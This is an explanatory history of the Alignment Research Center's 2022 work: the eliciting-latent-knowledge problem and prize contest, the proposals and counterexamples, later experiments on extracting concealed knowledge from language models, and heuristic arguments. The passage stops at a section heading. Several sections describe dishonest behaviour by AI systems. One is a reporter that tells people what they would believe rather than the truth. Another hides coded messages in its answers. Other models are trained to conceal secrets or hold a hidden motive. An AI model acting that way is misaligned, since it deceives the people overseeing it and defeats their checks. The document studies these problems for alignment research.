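# The Alignment Research Center in 2022: the ELK prize, heuristic arguments and ARC Evals

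## ARC at the start of 2022: its staff, its money and its research problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, especially systems more capable than the people who run them. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) described its subject as "intent alignment", which means building AI that is at least trying to do what its operators intend. He came from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast that December, Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

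During 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, began work on a formal theory of the educated guesses that mathematicians make when they have no proof, and took in a team under Beth Barnes that tested new AI models for dangerous abilities. The contest and the theory both grew out of a research problem that Christiano and two co-authors had set out in December 2021, while the testing was a new line of work. ARC has stayed small and now lists five full-time researchers, with Christiano as executive director. In September 2026 he gained a seat on OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

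### Two researchers and a hiring round

In January 2022 ARC's research staff was Christiano and Mark Xu. They wrote in *ARC is hiring!* that they aimed to find alignment strategies that would keep working however far machine learning was scaled up and however the resulting models worked internally. This rules out, for example, methods that rely on people spotting a model's mistakes, which fail once the model makes mistakes that people can't see.

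Christiano and Xu hoped to hire one or two more researchers early in the year, at $150,000 to $400,000 depending on experience, and offered interns $15,000 a month. Candidates filled in a short form, had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at the office. ARC also preferred a longer trial if the candidate could manage one. Applicants needed no background in alignment. Christiano and Xu mainly wanted people who liked inventing training algorithms and finding cases where they fail.

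Most of ARC's growth in 2022 was in its new evaluations project. In its tax filing for the year, which Intellispect reproduces, ARC reported hiring six people for that project, to do machine learning research, software engineering and data generation. Its only hires for theoretical research were three summer interns. Xu earned $365,792, near the top of the advertised range and more than half of what ARC spent on salaries that year. Christiano worked as president without pay. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was secretary and treasurer, and Daniel Dewey was a director.

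The search for theorists had added little to the permanent staff by December. In mid-2023, according to ARC's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the theory team was Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, plus zero to three temporary members. Hilton probably joined in late 2022 or afterwards, because he was still publishing with John Schulman of OpenAI in October 2022. Lucidodata's *ALIGNMENT RESEARCH CENTER* puts him at the top of ARC's pay list for 2023, at $298,652. The hiring process had also changed by 2023. Applicants began with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, because the research had run into concrete problems in those fields and ARC had a greater need for people trained in them.

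### The money

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 for ARC's general support. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates a second Open Philanthropy grant, of $1.25 million over two years, to November 2022. ARC received about $4.47 million in contributions during the year, so even if both grants are counted in full, nearly $3 million came from other donors. It spent about $1.43 million that year.

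The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November amid allegations that it had misused its customers' deposits. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and that it intended to return it. ARC said the decision was particularly straightforward in its case because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants. ARC set the $1.25 million aside, recorded it as a liability, and by 2024 had returned it to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

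### The diamond and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a toy example in which an AI runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has far too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so the owner leaves the controls to the AI and watches through a camera.

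The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome is good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast should win approval.

The weak point is that people approve videos, and a video can look fine when the diamond is gone. A complicated sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. This can happen without any ill will from the AI, because a search for plans whose videos people approve will find such plans if they exist and score well.

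More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors were not satisfied with that answer. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they didn't want a world in which powerful systems search for ways to fool people while people keep adding sensors to catch them. They would rather ask the AI, because they think the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since it could not correctly forecast what a tampered camera will show without some internal trace of it.

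To get at that knowledge, they propose a *reporter*, an added model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train one is to use only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is rewarded for matching their answers. The hope is that it stays honest on the hard cases.

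It may not, because two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* answers using the predictor's internal information about what happened. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond's material has gone and converts that into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* doesn't use that information. It works out from the video and the actions what a person looking at the same evidence would believe, and gives that as its answer.

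| What happened | What the camera shows | Human label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stopped the thief | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The thief walked out with the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A plan nobody can follow put a fake in its place | Diamond | None, because people would get it wrong | "Gone" | "Still there" |

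For a case *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the answer a person gives after seeing the evidence, and *t*(*x*) the answer that translates the predictor's state. Because the labels come from people, training looks for a reporter *r* with the smallest average error between *r*(*x*) and *h*(*x*). On the easy cases, both people and the predictor are right, so *t*(*x*) = *h*(*x*). A reporter that gives *h*(*x*) and one that gives *t*(*x*) therefore both have zero error, and the training data don't favor either. Their answers differ only in the last row of the table, which covers the cases that matter and that nobody can label.

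Labeling errors make the problem worse. If people mislabel one easy case in a hundred, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and still scores perfectly, while the direct translator is penalized for every true answer that contradicts a label. Christiano and his co-authors mostly set this aside and assume perfect labels, because the problem remains even then.

Training might not produce a human simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says only that it isn't obvious which of the two would result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its error. But if training did produce the simulator, the owner would again have a search that rewards tampering whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

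### Proposing and breaking

ARC's research method is a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", and the argument so far is one round of it. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker answers with a *counterexample*, a conceivable situation in which that strategy would yield a dishonest reporter. The builder may argue that the situation is incoherent or implausible, and the breaker may have to fill in details. If the counterexample stands, the builder needs a new strategy.

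The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly false answer and knows better, as when it correctly predicts every visible consequence of a theft but denies that the theft took place. Borderline cases don't count. To keep the details manageable, Christiano and colleagues usually suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. They defend this simplification, although real networks are messier, by arguing that a strategy meant to work for every predictor should not fail on a simple one.

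ARC's report goes through several of these rounds. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what she did, so she supplies the labels, which expose a reporter that imitates the watchers. If the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9, a watcher who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that copies the watcher gives the wrong answer. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person, one who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches all the operator's labels, but it still fails when a superhuman AI corrupts the camera's memory through some quirk of transistors that human physics doesn't describe.

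The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but gradient descent may still acquire knowledge with far less computing power than anything resembling science would need. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computing power to train. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than the unaligned AI, because it expects that developers under competitive pressure won't pay for much more. Within that limit, people may be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows.

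A bolder strategy, imitative generalization, skips the science and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them best predict the videos. But the best picture might contain no "diamond" or "robber", only unfamiliar variables, and then people couldn't use it to label anything. The remaining difficulty, which ARC calls *ontology identification*, is working out which parts of the model's picture correspond to the things people care about.

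Besides improving the data, training could penalize complex reporters. With a small predictor, this should favor the honest reporter, because the predictor has already found the diamond and translating its answer takes less machinery than simulating a whole person. But if the predictor reasons atom by atom, the translation could be longer than the simulation, and the penalty would then select the dishonest reporter. This counterexample seems to describe real networks less well than the others do. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the atomic version isn't especially realistic, but that other mismatches between human and machine concepts would probably have the same effect.

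These counterexamples are theoretical arguments. They show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. ARC wanted a guarantee because its founders feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also thought the stricter standard might make research easier. Describing one way an algorithm could fail takes an afternoon's thought, while measuring its behavior takes experiments. A strategy that has to work everywhere can also be fairly tested on the simplest imaginable cases. In his essay *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which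 misalignment looks unavoidable, which he thought would be worth having.

Many people told Christiano that the standard might be too strict. Any algorithm will fail under some conditions, so the method could reject a strategy that would have worked on every network anyone actually builds. Christiano answered that theoretical problems of this kind surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists, but he still listed feasibility among his biggest worries about the method.

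The December report left ELK unsolved. ARC expected to make considerably more progress by the end of 2022, either by coming closer to a solution or by understanding why the problem is so difficult. It soon offered prize money to outsiders who could propose a strategy it had not already broken.

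## The ELK prize: rules, proposals and payouts

ARC opened the contest in January 2022 and promised to judge every proposal submitted before 15 February. It would pay $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. An entry could therefore win without solving ELK, as long as breaking it required a new counterexample. The top prize was $50,000, for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also offered amounts in between for promising ideas that ARC already knew, and for entries that clarified the problem or presented a new counterexample.

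The published counterexamples describe a very unfavorable world, where honest translation can be arbitrarily more complicated and slower than imitating a person. The model can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Tampering may leave no trace that any later action would reveal, because it connects the camera and controls to a convincing simulation. An entrant's strategy had to cope with all of these features at once, unless the entrant argued that some were impossible or couldn't occur together.

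ARC doubted that better training data alone would be enough. It suspected that a winning strategy had to "open up the black box" and score a reporter on its internal structure as well as its answers.

### A contest for finding researchers

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, told potential entrants that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky also recommended the exercise to people who would never work there, as a fairly contained way to learn what alignment theory involves. He warned them that they would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. ARC invited "dumb" questions in public and offered to tell people who emailed a rough outline whether it might qualify.

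Karnofsky, who had never worked through a machine learning textbook, also entered and put in 20 to 30 hours. ARC judged his first-round proposals worth $15,000 but could not pay him because board members were ineligible.

### Who won what

Four people received prizes for ideas they had proposed before the contest: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple wrote that he had suggested moving 25 percent of his prize to Scott Viteri and believed ARC had done so. He thought he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit by Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the value if he comes second, so his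 share is a quarter.

The first round covered 30 proposals that 25 people sent before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in awards to eight people but lists only seven. Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. Viteri, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and an anonymous entrant called P received $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova $5,000. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel.

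Most entries came in after that, and ARC received 197 proposals in all. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and none reached $50,000. ARC cautioned against reading much into who won, since it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest.

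### Useful answers and hidden messages

The most popular idea among the successful entries, with versions credited to 16 people or teams, was to train a reporter that is useful to a second AI. The idea starts from the fact that only a direct translator's answers change when the diamond disappears but the video stays the same, so training might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a human simulator can vary its answers too. When the video leaves a question open, it can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick any story that fits the footage.

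Answers picked this way are hard for anyone to use, so the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's *activations*, the numbers that the predictor's network computes. Training rewards the reporter when the guesses are good, and an honest account of where the diamond went should improve them.

A dishonest reporter can help too, by hiding messages in its answers. The choice between "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" conveys one bit of information, and a long answer has room for many such choices. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so proposals vulnerable to it earned only an honorable mention. Better proposals limited the reporter to a few possible answers, such as yes and no, or removed variation in wording. They also checked that answers to different questions were consistent, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

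ARC replied that even then, a reporter could describe some things, such as the far side of the moon, however it liked without contradicting the video, and could hide a code in the description. Entrants could exclude questions about the moon, but tampering is harder to exclude. If someone might have faked the footage, it no longer settles many details of the room, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter would then answer even that question in whatever way best carried its code. ARC called it a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" that a reporter could do this, because inventing a consistent false world and encoding data in it may take too much computation. It paid prizes for proposals that it could break only in this way.

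### A screen in front of the camera

Marks was the only winner ARC listed for a *continuous* reporter, one whose answers change little when the world changes little. ARC illustrated the idea with a robber who steals the diamond while putting up a screen that shows the camera a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing wrong. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly the same event, so a direct translator answers "gone" both times, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "still there" on the tenth.

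Training could penalize that jump. Let *z* be the predictor's activations and *r*(*z*) the reporter's answer, expressed as a number. Developers would find pairs of situations whose activations, *z* and *z*′, are close together, and penalize the reporter for the difference between *r*(*z*) and *r*(*z*′).

The penalty makes sense only if similar activations represent similar worlds. A predictor might instead store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change abruptly all the time, and the penalty could favor the human simulator. One could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but even in the world itself, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity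 under which the penalty reliably favored the direct translator.

### Growing the reporter with the predictor

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training a series of reporters. The developer builds predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, each slightly stronger than the last, and trains a reporter for each. Training penalizes the difference between each reporter and the one before it, instead of the complexity of the final reporter.

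The weakest predictor may be so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it. Suppose that adapting the honest reporter to predictor *k* takes extra complexity *e*ₖ, and that building a human simulator takes *c*. If *e*ₖ is smaller than *c* at every step, the reporter stays honest throughout, even if the steps add up to far more than *c*. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that learns honesty early will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a larger change.

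ARC's counterexample to this strategy was a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. ARC illustrated it with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One model of the game could track every cell, while another tracks only "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be no intermediate model. A stronger predictor could run both models and average them, giving the new one a weight of, for example, 1 percent. Its predictions would barely change, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete translation for gliders. *e*ₖ could therefore jump above *c*, and adding a human simulator for the new part would be simpler. The resulting reporter might be honest about knowledge stored in one form but not the other.

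The remaining winning proposals mostly limited how many activations the reporter could use, compressed the activations first, or used the reporter to edit the predictor's state and asked people whether the consequences were plausible. ARC's counterexamples to these proposals varied in strength. For compression, ARC conceded that the dishonest strategy might take too much computation to be feasible.

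### Arguments over the verdict

ARC found several new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its very small team may have already found most of the accessible ideas. The proposals may also have converged because everyone started from the same ARC report and list of counterexamples.

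One entrant, apparently P, argued that ARC had not broken one of P's proposals. The proposal reverses the usual reporter by training a generator to produce the predictor's activations *z* from a question *Q* and its answer *A*, with a penalty for complexity. To answer a new question, one tries every possible answer and picks the one that makes *P*(*A*|*Q*) × *P*(*z*|*Q*, *A*) largest, which by Bayes' rule is the most probable answer given *z*. If the answer is "a diamond", an honest generator only has to represent a diamond, while a dishonest one must also work out what else might lead a person to give that answer, which increases its complexity penalty.

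ARC had classed this proposal with the reporters that are useful to a second AI. The entrant objected that hidden messages would gain the generator nothing, because it is trained to match the real distribution of activations. An ARC researcher then realized that they had been discussing different submissions. The researcher agreed that this one looked more promising than the versions that hidden messages defeat, but sketched another counterexample, in which the generator sometimes fills in the tampered footage first and then stops assuming that the person's answer is right. The researcher said this was not yet a formal description, and the thread did not settle the matter.

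Another dispute was about how unrealistic a counterexample may be. Some entrants had proposed rejecting any reporter whose internals would help another model predict people's beliefs. ARC answered that training could produce a human simulator so thoroughly scrambled that nobody could reuse its parts. A commenter pointed out that known methods for such scrambling need absurd amounts of computing resources, and quoted an estimate that a scrambled version of AES, a standard encryption function, would fill 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to run. ARC replied that scrambling multiplies the computation required by a constant, while its counterexamples allow honest translation to require more computation than imitation by any factor. The commenter accepted this under the contest's rules, but still expected a network trained to read the scrambled reporter to succeed in practice.

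After the results came out, Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick", but that ARC had not found a core obstruction. He thought there was "maybe 1/3rd chance" of solving the whole problem in the worst case, and that ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier version until it found a counterexample showing why the original was impossible.

A commenter called this a mistake because data generally fit many models. Picking out the right one requires an assumption about structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. The contest entries fit this objection fairly well. A continuous reporter might work for a predictor with smooth activations, and a series of reporters might work if no new way of predicting turns up, but ARC rejected both because a predictor could be built differently. These examples don't prove that every strategy fails, and ARC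 soon tried another, based on explaining how a model's predictions arise.

### What the contest did for the field

Several people later reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong, the forum where ARC had discussed the contest. One reviewer had entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley and remembered weekend retreats on ELK and people trading strategies over lunch and dinner. This reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The reviewer had also invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend stayed and later became a research resident at Anthropic. A second reviewer counted the report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community.

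They also had complaints. Many readers couldn't tell how a solution would fit into a larger plan for alignment, or why ARC insisted on the worst case. The first reviewer thought the shared focus might have reduced independent thinking. Another admitted to giving up after a few pages. The reviewers were already interested enough to write reviews, so their recollections can't show how many entrants would have joined the field anyway. The contest does seem to have worked at least modestly as recruitment. Hilton joined ARC, and Barnes came to lead its testing of new models, though both might have done so without the prize.

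### Getting language models to reveal what they know

No strategy that meets ARC's worst-case standard appears to have emerged since, but language models have given researchers something to test. Astral Codex Ten described a simple case in 2022. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak model answered that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced model, which was better at reproducing what people say, answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

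Many recent experiments use models with a planted secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to hide information, including one that hints at a secret word but never says it. On direct questions, the most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Reading the model's internals helped less, partly because a model that refuses to answer may never activate the secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more natural case, Qwen3 models that know the facts about sensitive topics but have learned to conceal them. Prefilling was again among the best methods. Both experiments tested concealment, but the researchers already knew the right answers, whereas in ELK nobody can check the answer.

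*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that difficulty. Its method fine-tunes a model on its own labels, chosen to cohere with one another. The method performed as well as training on correct labels in tests of mathematics and truthfulness, and better than training on human labels on tasks where models far surpass people. But a human simulator's answers could be coherent too, so coherence alone doesn't identify the honest reporter.

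Another approach, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), resembles a group of contest entries that proposed extrapolating from ordinary evaluators to better ones. Researchers tell a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then ask it at deployment to act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. ARC considered labeling evaluators this way in 2022, but expected the model to learn how the actual evaluators behaved and to go wrong when asked about one that could never have produced any of the training data.

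The closest thing to ELK's reporter is a language model that reads another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer questions about activations in plain English. They could recover a secret word and other information that fine-tuning had put into the target model, even when it appeared nowhere in the text that model was reading. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave these oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

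In 2026 Anthropic built something very close to the contest's most popular proposal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations recovered 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the originals, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

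This gave ARC's hidden-message counterexample a practical test, because rewording the descriptions should destroy any code they carried. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. They had first trained the describing model on ordinary summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In some earlier runs without that step, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising, much as one would expect from ARC's argument. They also think that enough further training would probably produce hidden codes.

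False descriptions are a more immediate problem than coded ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers began training a small system on deliberately false summaries. It ended with a score of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal system, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The normal system's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21 percent to 7.6 percent. A possible reason for the similar scores is that both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that detail contributes much of the information needed to rebuild the activation. The experiment used an older 7-billion-parameter model and little training data, and Anthropic's larger system makes true claims more often. Still, the result supports the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) that a description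 can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Such descriptions can still give an auditor leads. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied describing models to twelve fine-tuned models that were hiding a word, and the hidden word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of text positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to an AI auditor, which could then uncover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing that model's training data. They advise users to look for themes that recur across neighboring words and to confirm them by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty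 training data that explained why.

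## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

For each strategy in the contest, ARC had imagined a predictor that would make training favor the wrong reporter. It then turned to the question of why a model produces a given output. In the SmartVault, the predictor can use different calculations to predict the same picture for a real diamond and a fooled camera. A method that could explain the calculation might therefore tell the cases apart without anyone labeling them.

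The strictest explanation would be a mathematical proof, but ARC expected proofs about the behavior of modern neural networks to be impossible. Mathematicians often reason their way to good guesses about things they can't prove, though, and ARC wanted rules for making such guesses that a computer could apply. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, November 2022) posed finding these rules as an open problem.

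Unlike a proof, a *heuristic argument* supports only a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. It relies mainly on the *presumption of independence*. If you know the average of *X* and the average of *Y* but nothing about how they are related, your best guess for the average of *XY* is the product of the two averages. The mathematician Terence Tao had described nearly the same rule in a 2012 blog post. ARC wanted a general, fully precise version of it.

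### Counting twin primes

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², which gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*. For *N* = 1,000,000, that is about 5,240 pairs.

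The two events are in fact related, and each relation that someone notices changes the estimate. A prime *x* above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, but if *x* is not divisible by 3, the chance for *x* + 2 is only 1/2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime *p*, the factor is *p*(*p* − 2)/(*p* − 1)². Together these corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, raising it to about 6,920.

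The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from using ln *N* for every *x*, even though small numbers are prime more often than large ones. Adding up 1/(ln *x*)² over all the numbers instead, with the same correction, gives about 8,250.

The same reasoning can also fail completely. For pairs of primes (*x*, *x* + 1), it again predicts *N*/(ln *N*)², and because that number grows without limit, it predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounts for luck in where the primes fall but not for the chance that someone would notice a connection between the two numbers. Christiano and colleagues don't try to quantify that chance.

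An estimate needs only the relations people have noticed so far, while a proof has to rule out all the others, which is usually much harder. The twin prime conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026. Mathematicians can prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The best proven distance had stood at 246 since 2014, until Julia Stadlmann announced 240 on 31 August 2026. By 4 September, AI-assisted work had cut it to 212, 188 and then 186. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who announced the last figure, told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture was still far away. Before it reaches the conjecture's distance of 2, the current method meets a structural barrier that finer calculation won't remove.

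The presumption is also useful outside number theory. For example, it can be used to estimate the chance that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, gives all zeros. If the output bits are unbiased and independent, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 percent.

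Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously because, without formal rules, they couldn't check how easily they might have argued for false conclusions too.

Number theorists have something close to formal rules in the Cramér model, which treats the primes as a random set that contains each *x* with probability 1/ln *x*. But people have to judge informally which questions the model suits, and it misses the factor of 1.32. If an argument could repair the model by adding any true fact about the primes, a clever choice of facts could produce any conclusion.

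### A program that weighs arguments

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity *X* and a set of heuristic arguments, and must return a best guess of *X*'s value even when the set is empty. It takes a set because a single heuristic argument doesn't settle a question the way a proof does. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimator has to combine both reasons.

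Write Ẽ(*X*, Π) for the estimate of *X* given the set of arguments Π. ARC wanted six properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | For a fixed number *c*, Ẽ(*c*, Π) = *c* |
| Linearity | Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*, Π) = *a*Ẽ(*X*, Π) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*, Π) |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that *X* ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are added |
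| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on *X* leaves the estimate of *X* unchanged |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If Π gives no reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, Ẽ(*XY*, Π) = Ẽ(*X*, Π) × Ẽ(*Y*, Π) |

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. They could state the ones about irrelevant arguments and independence only informally, because a successful theory would have to define what counts as irrelevant or unrelated.

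A simple candidate for an estimator violates linearity. Its arguments are proofs that *X* lies between two bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds anyone has proved. Suppose *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so they sum to 1. The only provable bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so the estimator puts each at 1/2. These four estimates add up to 2, but the estimator puts the sum itself at 1. A sensible estimator would put each product at 1/4.

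ARC's list does not require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that would be an attractive property. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and the starting estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so this valid argument has doubled the error. Someone who knows all three values could increase the error on purpose by revealing only the misleading ones.

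ARC still hoped that some conclusions would hold up even when an opponent chose the arguments. For example, once an estimator has seen a formal version of the twin prime argument, further arguments shouldn't change its estimate much. An estimator could pass any fixed list of problems if the answers were written into it, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of test cases.

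### Tracking correlations

ARC proposed starting with Boolean circuits, which turn input bits into a 0 or a 1 through simple gates such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. The crudest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one small circuit that ARC worked through, the output is 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates gives 1. Each of those gates does so with probability 3/8, so the crude method gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47 percent. The true figure is 25 percent, because the two gates share an input and usually give the same output.

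Cumulant propagation, ARC's best attempt at a general estimator, is meant to account for such relations. Cumulants are a family of statistics that starts with the mean and the covariance. The higher ones measure how three or more variables vary together beyond what smaller groups of them explain. If the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, their joint cumulant is zero. Setting unknown cumulants to zero therefore extends the presumption of independence to cases where some of the relations are known. The estimator goes through the circuit gate by gate, using the arguments as advice about which cumulants to track and treating the rest as zero.

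For three events with known pairwise relations, this gives

E[*XYZ*] ≈ E[*X*]E[*YZ*] + E[*Y*]E[*XZ*] + E[*Z*]E[*XY*] − 2E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*].

Suppose that exactly one of three equally likely events will happen. Each has probability 1/3 and no two can happen together, so the first three terms are zero and the formula gives −2/27 for the probability that all three happen. The correct probability is 0. ARC's estimator often returns values below 0 or above 1, which cannot be probabilities, so Christiano and colleagues considered it inadequate. They thought finding a coherent way to generalize the presumption of independence was probably the largest obstacle to the project.

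### Rare failures and a faked diamond

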